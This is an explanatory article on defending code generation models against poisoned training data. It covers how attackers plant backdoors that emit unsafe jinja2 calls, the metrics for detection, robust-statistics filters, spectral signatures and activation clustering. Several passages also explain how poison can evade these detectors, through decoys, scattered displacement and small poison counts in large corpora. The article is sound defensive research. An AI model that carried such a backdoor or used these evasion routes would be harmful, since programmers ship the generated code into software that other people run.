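# Forensic tracing and robust statistics as defences against poisoned training data, and their use on code generation models

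## Data poisoning and the points at which the two defences act

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker places chosen examples in a machine-learning model's training data, and the trained model then behaves as the attacker wants, usually on a narrow class of inputs and with little change elsewhere. Two families of defence act at different points. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when a minority of the data is arbitrary, supplies methods that find bad examples or limit their influence before or during training. Forensic tracing starts after an attack has been observed and works back to the training examples that caused it. Researchers developed both largely on image classifiers. Code generation models are a newer target, and poisoning them can have serious consequences because programmers put the generated code into software that other people run.

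### How a poisoned file reaches a code model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a smaller collection of text. A code completion model is a language model for source code that suggests the likely continuation of the lines a programmer has typed. According to *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), developers of these models almost always gather their training code from public repositories, such as those on GitHub.

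That habit gives attackers a way in. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, divide the making of a model into data collection, preprocessing, training and evaluation, and an attacker needs access only to the first. A code corpus draws on thousands of repositories, and every owner can add or change files in their own. Corpus builders typically select repositories by popularity, which is a weak barrier. Schuster and colleagues reported that 600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") were then enough to put a Python repository among the top 5,000, and that fake accounts can supply stars. Attackers can also use ready-made datasets, since practitioners download these from sites such as Hugging Face without checking them for security, as Improta (2025) observes in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*. Evaluation may not reveal the poisoning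 either, because a large network can memorise a few odd examples without scoring noticeably worse on ordinary tests.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving jinja2, a Python library that fills a template with data to produce a web page. Web applications usually call it in a way that escapes the data first, turning characters a browser would treat as code into harmless text. Another way of calling it skips that step. If a programmer uses this second way on data from strangers, a stranger can run their own code on the server or in other visitors' browsers. The page looks the same either way, at least until someone abuses it.

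Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and randomly selected 80,000 of them as clean data. For the simplest of the eight attacks they compared, they added 20 poisoned files in which the unsafe call followed a particular piece of text, then fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model from Salesforce, on the mixture. The resulting model produced the unsafe call for 52% of the prompts designed to elicit it. Across all eight attacks, this rate ranged from 17%, for an attack that used 140 poisoned files, to 72%.

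The poisoning rate, ε, is the share of the examples under inspection that are poisoned. Here it is 20 in 80,020, or about 0.025%. A defender who has some reason to look at web templates can raise ε by first setting aside every file unrelated to them. This leaves the same 20 poisoned files among far fewer others, which makes the search easier.

Large datasets may not be protected by dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that a successful attack took roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset, and saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Twenty poisoned files may therefore do about as much damage in a corpus of eight million files as in one of eighty thousand, while the poisoned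 fraction ε falls a hundredfold and the defender's search becomes harder.

### Triggers, labels and their absence

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model has learned from poisoned data, and the trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea to a 2017 attack called BadNets. The researchers behind it stuck a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class and handled other images normally. In the jinja2 case the trigger is a line of comment text in the programmer's file. (Poisoning can also aim to ruin a model across the board, but NIST notes that the ordinary performance figures usually give such an attack away.)

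The older literature on classifiers sorts attacks by what the attacker can alter. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, call an attack dirty-label if the attacker can change both a training example and its label, as in BadNets, and clean-label if the attacker can change only the example. Clean-label poisoning is a realistic threat in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared collection but antivirus engines assign its label. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

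Some attacks need no trigger. Shan and colleagues define a triggerless attack on a classifier as one that makes the model misclassify one particular, unmodified input. In code generation, the term covers a wider effect. Improta studies models that learn to generate code from English descriptions by training on pairs of descriptions and programs. The attacker keeps the description but replaces the secure program with an insecure one that does the same job. The poisoned pair contains no odd word or symbol to mark it. After training, the model generates vulnerable code for any user whose ordinary request resembles the targeted descriptions.

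The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks fits code models poorly. In a description-to-code dataset, the program serves as the label, so the attack Improta describes is arguably dirty-label. But the insecure program still performs the described task, so it is not wrong in the way that the label "dog" is wrong for a cat. In code completion there is no separate label, because the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. It is more useful to distinguish attacks by whether the poisoned examples share a trigger.

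The use of the word "trigger" varies. Schuster and colleagues apply it to an ordinary situation in a program, such as the line where a programmer has to choose an encryption mode and the poisoned model recommends a weak one. Their attacker cannot alter what the victim types, so the attack has to rely on situations that arise anyway. By the definitions above, an attack that works in every such situation is triggerless.

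Whether an attack uses a trigger matters because most filters search for something that sets the poisoned examples apart, such as a shared trigger. Many filters look for this difference in each example's representation, the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input. One such difference is a spectral signature, which is extra variance that poisoned examples add along one direction of those vectors. Without a trigger, the poisoned examples may not produce this kind of anomaly.

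### Before, during and after training

A defender can intervene at three points, with different materials in hand at each.

| Point of action | What the defender holds | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, before the final training run | The training data, and often a provisional model trained on it | A list of suspect examples, and a dataset without them |
| Robust estimation, during training | The training data and control of the training procedure | A model on which the poisoned examples have had less effect |
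| Tracing, after an incident | The training data, usually the trained model, and an attack event | The examples responsible for that event |

The first row includes the word "final" because a filter based on representations needs a model already trained on the suspect data. The defender trains once, examines the representations, removes the suspect examples and trains again. Static analysis, which scans source code for known unsafe patterns without running it, needs no model and can work on the raw files.

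Robust estimation can make a model sounder without identifying the poisoned files or the attacker. NIST describes two forms of robust training. One trains several models and has them vote on the output. The other uses a trimmed loss, which leaves the examples that the model fits worst out of the loss calculation.

An attack event is the observed input together with the bad output. In the jinja2 case, it is the programmer's unfinished file plus the unsafe lines the model suggested. Shan and colleagues' tracer clusters the training examples and prunes away the innocent clusters. They assume that the investigator has the attack event, the training data, the model's parameters and architecture, and the training pipeline. Gao and colleagues' tracer, CodeTracer, uses only the fine-tuning data and the reported event, because they assume that a provider will not have stored the gradients (the signals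 by which each example moved the parameters during training). In both cases, the investigator does not know what kind of attack it was or how many poisoned examples there are.

Tracing has an advantage over filtering because it starts from an observed attack. Before an incident the backdoor is dormant, so whoever designs a filter has to guess what poisoned examples look like. After an incident, the investigator has an example of what the poisoned data taught the model. Tracing also covers poisoning that no filter can catch. Shan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who breaks into the server after the filter has run and before training starts.

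Forensic tracing can begin only after someone notices the attack. The mistake is easy to see when an image classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When a completion model suggests unsafe rendering, the code still works and resembles what programmers write themselves, so a developer could well accept it and never file a report. A trace also covers only the observed attack, and Shan and colleagues explicitly leave unrelated backdoors planted by a second attacker out of scope. Gao and colleagues concede that a fabricated report could mislead their method, and suggest that a person review reports before tracing begins.

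### Counting hits and false alarms

Filters and tracers both return a list of flagged examples, so the same measures apply to each. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. A method can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or very high precision by flagging only the one file it is surest of, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

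F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Accuracy, the share of all examples classified correctly, is more familiar but is a poor measure here because nearly all the examples are clean.

A filter that picked 10% of the files in the jinja2 case at random would flag 8,002 files, of which on average 2 would be poisoned and 8,000 clean. Its recall would be 10% and its precision 0.025%, the same as the poisoning rate, as expected from guessing. Its accuracy would still be 90%, and a filter that flagged nothing would reach 99.97%. Accuracy is also misleading in real results. One of the methods that Gao and colleagues compared with their own missed 86% of the poisoned files but still classified 79,988 of the 80,020 files correctly.

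The general relation is short. Let r be the recall and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of clean examples that the method wrongly flags. Then

precision = εr / (εr + (1 − ε)f)

When the poisoned fraction ε is tiny, the false positive rate f must also be tiny for a method to be precise. With 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a method that finds all 20 reaches 50% precision only if it wrongly flags at most 20 clean files, and 90% only if it wrongly flags at most two. Rates rounded to two decimal places are too coarse to show this difference. Gao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00 for CodeTracer on the simplest attack, but it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. It found nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, so its precision was about one third.

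The same relation makes detectors look better in experiments where more of the data is poisoned. Improta ran the static analyser Semgrep over 1,200 examples. With 60 of them poisoned (5%), it caught 35, missed 25 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones, for a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.40. With 240 poisoned (20%), precision rose to 0.80 and F1 to 0.70, but recall rose only to 0.62. Most of the gain came from the fourfold increase in poisoned examples, since the tool was hardly better at recognising them. If the rates from the 5% test held in the jinja2 case, Semgrep would catch about 12 of the 20 poisoned files and wrongly flag some 5,600 clean ones.

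Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged files. A filter discards them, so each false alarm removes one clean training example. A provider that discards 8,000 clean files out of 80,000 still has 72,000, and the model will probably perform almost as well, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and lose some clean data in exchange for higher recall. It is harder to say how much recall is enough. Shan and colleagues describe poisoning as a group effect that needs a critical mass of examples, which suggests that removing most of the 20 poisoned files might stop the attack. But a defender has no obvious way to know how many examples make up the critical mass, and if Souly and colleagues are right, adding more clean data will not raise that number.

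False positives matter more in tracing, because its output can lead to an accusation. Records of where each file came from can link a flagged file to an account, a data vendor or a breached server, so Shan and colleagues demand very high precision. They also want high recall, since several parties may have planted the poison together and a partial list would miss some of them. At a precision of one third, two out of every three flagged files would come from people who had poisoned nothing, some of whom may have written careless template code. Someone could review sixty flagged files before anyone is accused, but eight thousand would be too many.

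## How robust statistics finds a corrupted minority

Robust statistics is older than machine-learning security. John Tukey and Peter Huber founded the field in the 1960s, when the worry was gross errors in measurements rather than attackers. Huber's contamination model treats a dataset as a sample from a mixture of two probability distributions:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of the clean examples and Q can be any distribution. Each example comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. The statistician sees only the mixture and wants to estimate a property of P, usually its mean. For poisoned training data, ε is the poisoning rate, Q is the distribution of the attacker's examples, and each example is a point whose coordinates are the values in its representation.

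Huber's adversary must choose Q without seeing the clean sample. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) assumes a stronger adversary, who inspects the n clean points and replaces up to εn of them with others. An attacker who adds files to a public code corpus can read the clean files first but cannot delete other people's. A method that withstands the stronger adversary therefore also withstands this attacker.

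### Why a mean breaks and a median holds

In a sample of 1,000 numbers, moving one number by a distance R moves the mean by R/1,000. Nothing limits R, so a single bad number can move the mean by any amount.

The median depends only on the order of the numbers, so it hardly matters how far out a bad point lies. Suppose the clean numbers follow a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and an attacker places a share ε of the sample far to the right. Half of the whole sample lies below the median, and that half is all clean, so it makes up a share 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the clean numbers. At ε = 10% that share is 55.6%, and the median is 0.14 instead of 0. At ε = 1% the median is 0.013. The error is roughly 1.25ε, however large the attacker's numbers are.

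No method can do better than an error proportional to ε. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that when two Gaussians have means a distance of order ε apart, one can choose a different Q for each so that the two mixtures are identical. Nobody can then tell which Gaussian produced the clean data, however large the sample.

The median becomes less reliable for representations, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Its obvious extension, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each coordinate separately. But a poisoned point can be extreme in every coordinate at once, so the same 10% of points can shift every median by 0.14. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total error in d dimensions is then 0.14 × √d, which is 1.4 for 100 coordinates and 14 for 10,000. In general, the error grows like ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample, has the same weakness.

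Tukey proposed a median that takes account of every direction in space, so its error stays proportional to ε. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the known shortcuts get worse as the dimension grows. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) recall Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust estimators then available seemed unable to handle even a medium-sized regression problem, with a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

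### Why distance from the centre does not help

Throwing away the points farthest from the centre and averaging the rest is simpler, but the following example shows why it fails. A dataset has 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with the clean ones drawn from a Gaussian centred at zero with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker replaces some of the points with others at distance 10 from the centre, all in the same direction.

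The clean points also lie about 10 from the centre, even though each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. A clean point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so its typical distance is √100 = 10. About 95% of clean points fall between 8.6 and 11.4. The poisoned points are in the middle of that range, so any distance cut-off that removes them also removes about half the clean data.

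The poisoned points all deviate in the same direction, whereas clean points scatter in all directions, so their deviations largely cancel in the average. If 100 poisoned points make up 10% of the data and lie 10 units from the clean mean, they move the overall mean by 1.0. If their shared direction runs equally along all the coordinates, the coordinate-wise median moves even further, by 1.4.

(Since the poisoned points in this example are identical, a search for duplicates would find them. An attacker can avoid that by sharing only part of the displacement and scattering the rest at random, at the cost of moving the mean less.)

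### Corruption that moves the mean inflates the variance

A small group of points can move the mean a long way only by lying far out in the same direction, and this raises the variance in that direction. In 2016, two groups independently found fast methods that rely on this fact: Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*.

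The arithmetic is short. Suppose a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ along some direction. Those points must then lie, on average, at least δ/ε from the true mean along it. Variance averages squared distances, so they contribute at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. When ε is small, this is a large contribution for a modest shift. Moving the mean by 1 with 10% of the points adds at least 10 to a variance that ought to be 1.

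The defender does not know which direction to check, and in 100 dimensions there are infinitely many. The covariance matrix is a d × d table from which one can compute the variance of the data along any direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most, and its top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Standard software finds both quickly, so the defender can avoid the search over every direction that made Tukey's median so slow to compute.

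The exact variance along the line joining the clean mean to the poisoned mean has three parts. If D is the distance between the two means, it is

(1 − ε) × (variance of the clean points) + ε × (variance of the poisoned points) + ε(1 − ε)D²

In the example, the clean variance is 1, the poisoned points do not vary at all and D² is 100. The formula then gives these values:

| Poisoned points among 1,000 | Shift of the mean | Variance in the shared direction |
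|---|---|---|
| 100 (ε = 10%) | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 (ε = 1%) | 0.1 | 1.98 |
| 1 (ε = 0.1%) | 0.01 | 1.10 |

These values have to be compared with what clean data would produce, because the top eigenvalue of a finite sample exceeds 1 even without poison. With only n = 1,000 points in d = 100 dimensions, some directions will show extra variance by chance, and the top eigenvector is the direction with the most variance. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* gives (1 + √(d/n))² as the value that the top eigenvalue of clean data approaches in large samples, which is 1.73 here. A variance of 9.9 is far above this and 1.98 is still detectable, but 1.10 is not, because many directions vary more than that by chance.

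Under the same theory, an unusual direction raises the top eigenvalue above what clean data would give only if its true variance exceeds 1 + √(d/n), which is 1.32 in the example. The formula assumes large Gaussian samples, so it is only a rough guide here, but it puts the detection limit between three and four poisoned points in 1,000.

### The filter, step by step

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned the variance test into an algorithm that removes points, known as the filter. In outline, it works as follows.

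1. Discard any point whose distance from the rough centre of the data is far greater than √d. Clean points almost never lie there, so this step costs little, and it limits how much a single poisoned point can add to the variance.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
3. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector, v.
4. If the top eigenvalue is below a limit slightly above 1, stop and return the mean.
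5. Otherwise, score each point by its distance from the mean along v alone.
6. Find a cut-off beyond which there are several times more points than a Gaussian would put there, and remove every point beyond it.
7. Go back to step 2.

Step 6 works because a small share of points can add a lot of variance only by lying far out. When the variance along v is too large, the clean points account for only about 1 of it, so the rest must come from a few points with very high scores. Some clean points also lie beyond any cut-off, but the bell curve limits how many. The filter uses a cut-off where the number of points beyond it far exceeds that limit, so most of the points it removes are poisoned. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse, fewer than a third of the points removed in each pass are clean, so the whole run removes less than one clean point for every two poisoned ones.

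At ε = 10% in the example, the poisoned points shift the mean to 1.0. Measured from this mean along v, the clean points cluster around −1 and the poisoned ones are at 9. Any cut-off between about 6 and 9 satisfies the published test and removes all 100 poisoned points and practically no clean ones. On the next pass, the 900 remaining clean points have a top eigenvalue of about 1.78, which is what chance alone produces for a sample of that size. At ε = 1%, the sample's top eigenvector is slightly off the true direction, but the ten poisoned points still score around 9, while hardly any clean point scores beyond 4. At 0.1%, chance determines the direction of the top eigenvector, and the single poisoned point gets a score typical of clean points.

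The repetition matters because an attacker can plant decoys. Lai and colleagues describe an attack that places a few points far out on both sides of the centre along one line, and the rest in a group closer to the centre, at right angles to that line. The decoys balance each other, so they do not move the mean, but they dominate the variance and determine the top eigenvector. A method that computed the covariance only once would examine the wrong direction. The filter removes the decoys, recomputes the covariance and can then find the group that moves the mean.

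Lai and colleagues handle decoys differently. After discarding the most distant points, they split the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half, they use the ordinary mean, because the poisoned points cannot have moved it far. They repeat the procedure within the high-variance half until a single dimension remains, where they take a median. When the clean data has equal variance in all directions, the error grows like ε√(log d). From 100 coordinates to 10,000, √(log d) rises only from about 2 to 3, while √d rises from 10 to 100.

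### The stopping rule and the guarantee

The stopping limit in step 4 is 1 + Cε log(1/ε), where C is a constant. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) explains the logarithm. The most extreme share ε of clean Gaussian points have squared scores of order log(1/ε), so they alone account for about ε log(1/ε) of the variance. With a stricter limit, the filter might remove too many clean points.

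Stopping is safe when the top eigenvalue is small, because the poisoned points can then shift the mean only slightly. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, the term ε(1 − ε)D² in the three-part formula above is no larger than about λ, so D is at most about √(λ/ε). The poisoned points shift the mean by εD, which is therefore at most about √(ελ). The defender can check the top eigenvalue without knowing which points are poisoned.

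With the stopping limit put in for λ, the guarantee is an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)), whatever the number of dimensions. At ε = 10% that expression is 0.15, compared with an ε√d of 1 in 100 dimensions and 10 in 10,000. (All these figures leave out constant factors.) It holds under three assumptions about the clean data:

- The variance is 1 in every direction, or the defender knows the covariance and can rescale the data to make it so.
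- Extreme values are no more common in any direction than a Gaussian would allow.
- The sample contains at least about d/ε² points, times some logarithmic factors.

In 100 dimensions, the theorem's guarantee requires about 10,000 points at ε = 10% and a million at 1%, so the 1,000-point example is too small at every poisoning rate in the table. With C = 1 and ε = 10%, for instance, the stopping limit would be 1.23, but the top eigenvalue of a clean 1,000-point sample reaches 1.73 by chance alone. Anyone who runs the filter on so few points has to set the limit above this noise and work without the guarantee.

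If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, and nothing about extreme values, a randomised version of the filter still works. It removes points with a probability that rises with their squared score, and its error is of order σ√ε. For σ = 1, σ√ε is 0.32 at ε = 10% and 0.1 at ε = 1%. In the implementation by Diakonikolas and colleagues, this version stops when the top eigenvalue falls to 9. It would therefore filter the example at 10%, where the variance is 9.9, but would not remove the ten poisoned points at 1%. Those points move the mean by only 0.1, which is within the guaranteed error.

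*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) improves on these results for Gaussian data. Its algorithm reaches an error proportional to ε, the best possible, in a running time almost proportional to the size of the data. The algorithm assumes Huber's weaker adversary. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm in a broad class can remove the logarithmic factor from the error when the adversary can inspect and replace clean points.

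The filter also works in practice when the data fit the theory. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it in 2017 on synthetic Gaussian data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% corruption. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging only the clean points, while the errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and pruning by distance all grew with the dimension. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no points because its constants were so conservative. They therefore adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of corrupted points, ε. This requires a decent estimate of ε, which a defender facing an unknown attacker does not have.

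A more serious gap for someone defending a model is that the guarantee covers only the mean, and the filter can meet it without removing every poisoned point. If the attacker places points at distance √d in random directions, it may be impossible to tell them from clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore aim to catch only the outliers that matter to the estimate. But a backdoor does not have to work through the mean, so twenty poisoned files could leave the average representation almost unchanged and still teach a model to write unsafe template code. Under its assumptions, the filter gives a defender fairly good precision but no guarantee of recall, and a dataset that passes the stopping test may still contain a working attack.

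### What the clean data and the poison must look like

Methods that use the variance test work only if the clean examples are well behaved and the poisoned ones are numerous enough, or far enough from the clean ones, to be detected.

Theorists call clean data stable if deleting any fraction ε of the points changes the mean and variance only slightly in every direction. A large enough Gaussian sample is stable, but a dataset with a small, distant group of legitimate points is not, because deleting that group changes the variance a great deal. The filter cannot distinguish such a group from poison.

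Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on genetic records of about 1,400 Europeans, in which the two directions of greatest variance roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Adding artificial points ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, so they were outliers to an algorithm designed to detect small, distant groups. A code corpus could easily contain similar groups, such as the few files that use a rare library or an unusual style.

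The covariance of the clean data also causes difficulty, because representations do not have variance 1 in every direction. A corpus that mixes web applications with numerical software may vary strongly along the direction that separates them, even without any poison. A defender can estimate the clean covariance robustly and rescale, but this takes on the order of d²/ε² points instead of d/ε². Diakonikolas and colleagues ran short of memory in their covariance experiments and went no higher than 100 dimensions.

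How visible the poison is depends roughly on εD², the poisoning rate times the squared distance between the two means. If the attacker uses a quarter as many poisoned points, those points must lie twice as far out to be equally visible. A larger sample with the same ε makes the poison easier to detect, because chance variation shrinks. With 100,000 points in 100 dimensions, of which 100 are poisoned, the variance in the shared direction is still 1.10, but chance alone now produces variances only up to 1.06, so the poison is detectable.

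Attackers may not need to keep ε the same as the dataset grows. If the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, as Souly and colleagues found, then extra clean data favours the attacker, because the variance added by the poison falls in proportion to 1/n while the noise falls only in proportion to 1/√n. For 20 poisoned points at distance 10 in 100 dimensions, the poison stops being visible when the dataset exceeds about 40,000 examples. With 80,020 files, as in the jinja2 case, the variance would be 1.025, but it would have to be about 1.035 for the poison to be visible. If the defender first narrowed the search to 1,000 files about web templates, the same 20 points would raise the variance to 2.9, well above the noise level of 1.73.

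The defender can also try to increase D, the distance between clean and poisoned examples, by changing which numbers describe each example. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses a trained network's representations and proves that the test separates the two groups when D² is at least 6σ²/ε. A method called SEVER uses gradients instead.

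## Filtering training examples by the model's internal representations

A variance test works poorly on raw images because photographs of birds differ in thousands of ways, while a poisoned photograph may differ from its clean version by a single pixel. Tran and colleagues therefore ran the test on a trained network's representations. They reasoned that because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label of every poisoned example, training should strengthen the signal the trigger produces inside the network. A negligible change in the input would then become a large one in the later layers.

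### Spectral signatures, step by step

They studied a BadNets-style attack, which adds a trigger to some images from one class (the source class) and relabels them as another (the target class). All the poisoned images share a label, so the defender can examine one class at a time. (A corpus for code completion has no labels, so its defender needs another way to divide the data.) The procedure has seven steps.

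1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For one class, collect the representation of every training example with that label from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the class mean from each representation and stack the results into a matrix with one row per example.
4. Find the matrix's top right singular vector, v. This is the same direction as the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
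5. Score each example by its squared projection, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is its representation and R̄ the class mean.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Do the same for every other class, then retrain from a new random starting point.

This amounts to a single pass of the filter from robust statistics, without its stopping test. It removes the same number of examples from a class whether or not the class contains poison. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from every class, or 3,750 in all. If all 250 are in one class, at most 6.7% of the removed images are poisoned.

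### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the top direction is certain to separate the two groups. Let D be the distribution of the clean representations and W that of the poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. Let F = (1 − ε)D + εW be their mixture, with ε between 0 and 1/2, and suppose that neither D nor W has a variance above σ² in any direction. The lemma states that if

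‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then D and W are "ε-spectrally separable". This means that some cut-off t satisfies two conditions, where v is the top eigenvector of the covariance of F:

- Less than a share ε of the clean points lie farther than t from the mean of F along v.
- Less than a share ε of the poisoned points lie closer than t to that mean along v.

Flagging every example beyond t would therefore give a recall above 1 − ε and a precision above one half. But the defender does not know t, so the procedure removes a fixed number of examples instead.

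In the proof, if the gap between the means is wide enough, it adds more variance than the clean data can produce in any other direction, so v must point roughly along the line joining them. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many points of either group can lie far from their own mean. The lemma describes whole distributions. For a finite sample, the constant rises from 6 to 10, the sample size must be of order d log n/ε, and the conclusion holds with probability at least 9/10.

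The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work on data that fail it. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, the squared distance between the means is 100. At ε = 10% the lemma requires 60, so it applies. At ε = 1% it requires 600, so it does not apply, but removing the fifteen highest-scoring points would still remove all ten poisoned ones. The requirement is this strict because the lemma uses Chebyshev's inequality, which has to cover every distribution with the given variance, including ones with far more extreme values than a Gaussian.

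### What happened on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random colour and position, and they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They took the representations from its second-to-last residual unit because that layer gave the best results on average. The poisoned models classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data.

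In nine of the sixteen runs in their main table, one round of removal left no poisoned images. The worst run was an attack on the bird class with 250 poisoned images, of which 57 remained (a recall of 77%). Before the removal, the model classified 74.2% of triggered test images as birds. After retraining, the figure was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. The 57 remaining images had almost no effect, which fits Shan and colleagues' description of poisoning as a group effect.

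The same procedure failed on raw pixels, even when the researchers switched off data augmentation, the random flips and shifts during training that move the trigger around. On the representations, two simpler statistics, the length of the representation and its projection onto a random direction, separated clean from poisoned images only partly. When the researchers added backdoored cars to the cat class, the top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the length of the mean vector rose only from 89.4 to 89.7.

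Variety among a class's clean examples raises σ², which could weaken the defence. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". With pets as the target class, one round of removal left no poisoned images in any of eight runs. With poisoned pets relabelled as cars, at most six remained. In the network's representations, the poisoned images were apparently much farther from the class than cats were from dogs.

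This works only if the poisoned examples lie to one side of the clean ones, and the direction separating them is the one in which the class as a whole varies most. The second condition turned out to be less reliable.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from a similar observation. A poisoned network classifies both a clean speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed limit signs, but for different reasons, and the difference should be visible in its activations. For each class, their method reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that vary independently of one another. It then uses k-means with k = 2 to divide the points into two groups, minimising the sum of squared distances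 from each point to the centre of its group.

K-means always returns two groups, even when a class is perfectly clean, so the defender still has to judge them. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70/30. A class with 15% poison usually split 15/85, so a small group is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups describe the data. It was 0.11 or less for clean classes and usually at least 0.15 for poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
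- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect group and has it classify that group. Clean examples should mostly get their own label back, and poisoned ones should go to their source class. The ratio of the first count to the second was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Reclassification was the most reliable test, although it requires an extra training run. It also relies on the poisoned images being mislabelled. If the attacker poisons images that belong to the target class, a new model will probably assign them the same label, and the group will look clean.

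On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method detected the poison with an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews, where the researchers had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. It still worked when a class combined three different digits and when the poison came from several source classes.

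Poison made up at least 10% of the target class in all these tests, and k-means gets worse at separating it as that share falls. Suppose the poisoned points are a fraction ε of the class and form a tight group at distance D from the clean mean. Splitting them off lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by ε(1 − ε)D². Cutting a clean Gaussian cloud in half across its widest direction lowers it by about 0.64λ, where λ is the variance in that direction. K-means favours the split with the larger reduction. To separate the poisoned group at ε = 10%, it needs D to exceed about 2.7 standard deviations of the widest direction. At 1%, D has to exceed 8. Activation clustering therefore needs poisoned examples that form their own group, large or distant enough to be the most obvious division in the class.

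### When the top direction is the wrong one

Both methods were less effective against smaller attacks. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with trucks relabelled as deer and a single pixel as the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures found 471 and the backdoor disappeared. With 250, the method found 103, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. With 125, the attack worked on 63% of triggered images. The method found none of those 125, while removing the same number of images at random would have caught four or five.

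A result worse than chance suggests that the method used an unhelpful direction. This can happen when clean data vary more in some directions than in others. For example, clean points might have variance 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B, while poisoned points make up 5% of the data and all sit 8 units from the clean mean along B.

| Variance | Along A | Along B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean points alone | 100 | 1 |
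| All points together | 95 | 4.0 |
| All points, after whitening by their own covariance | 1 | 1 |
| All points, after whitening by the clean covariance | 0.95 | 4.0 |

The poison has quadrupled the variance along B, but the variance along A is still far larger, so spectral signatures would score the points along A. The poisoned points are exactly in the middle along A, so they would get the lowest scores.

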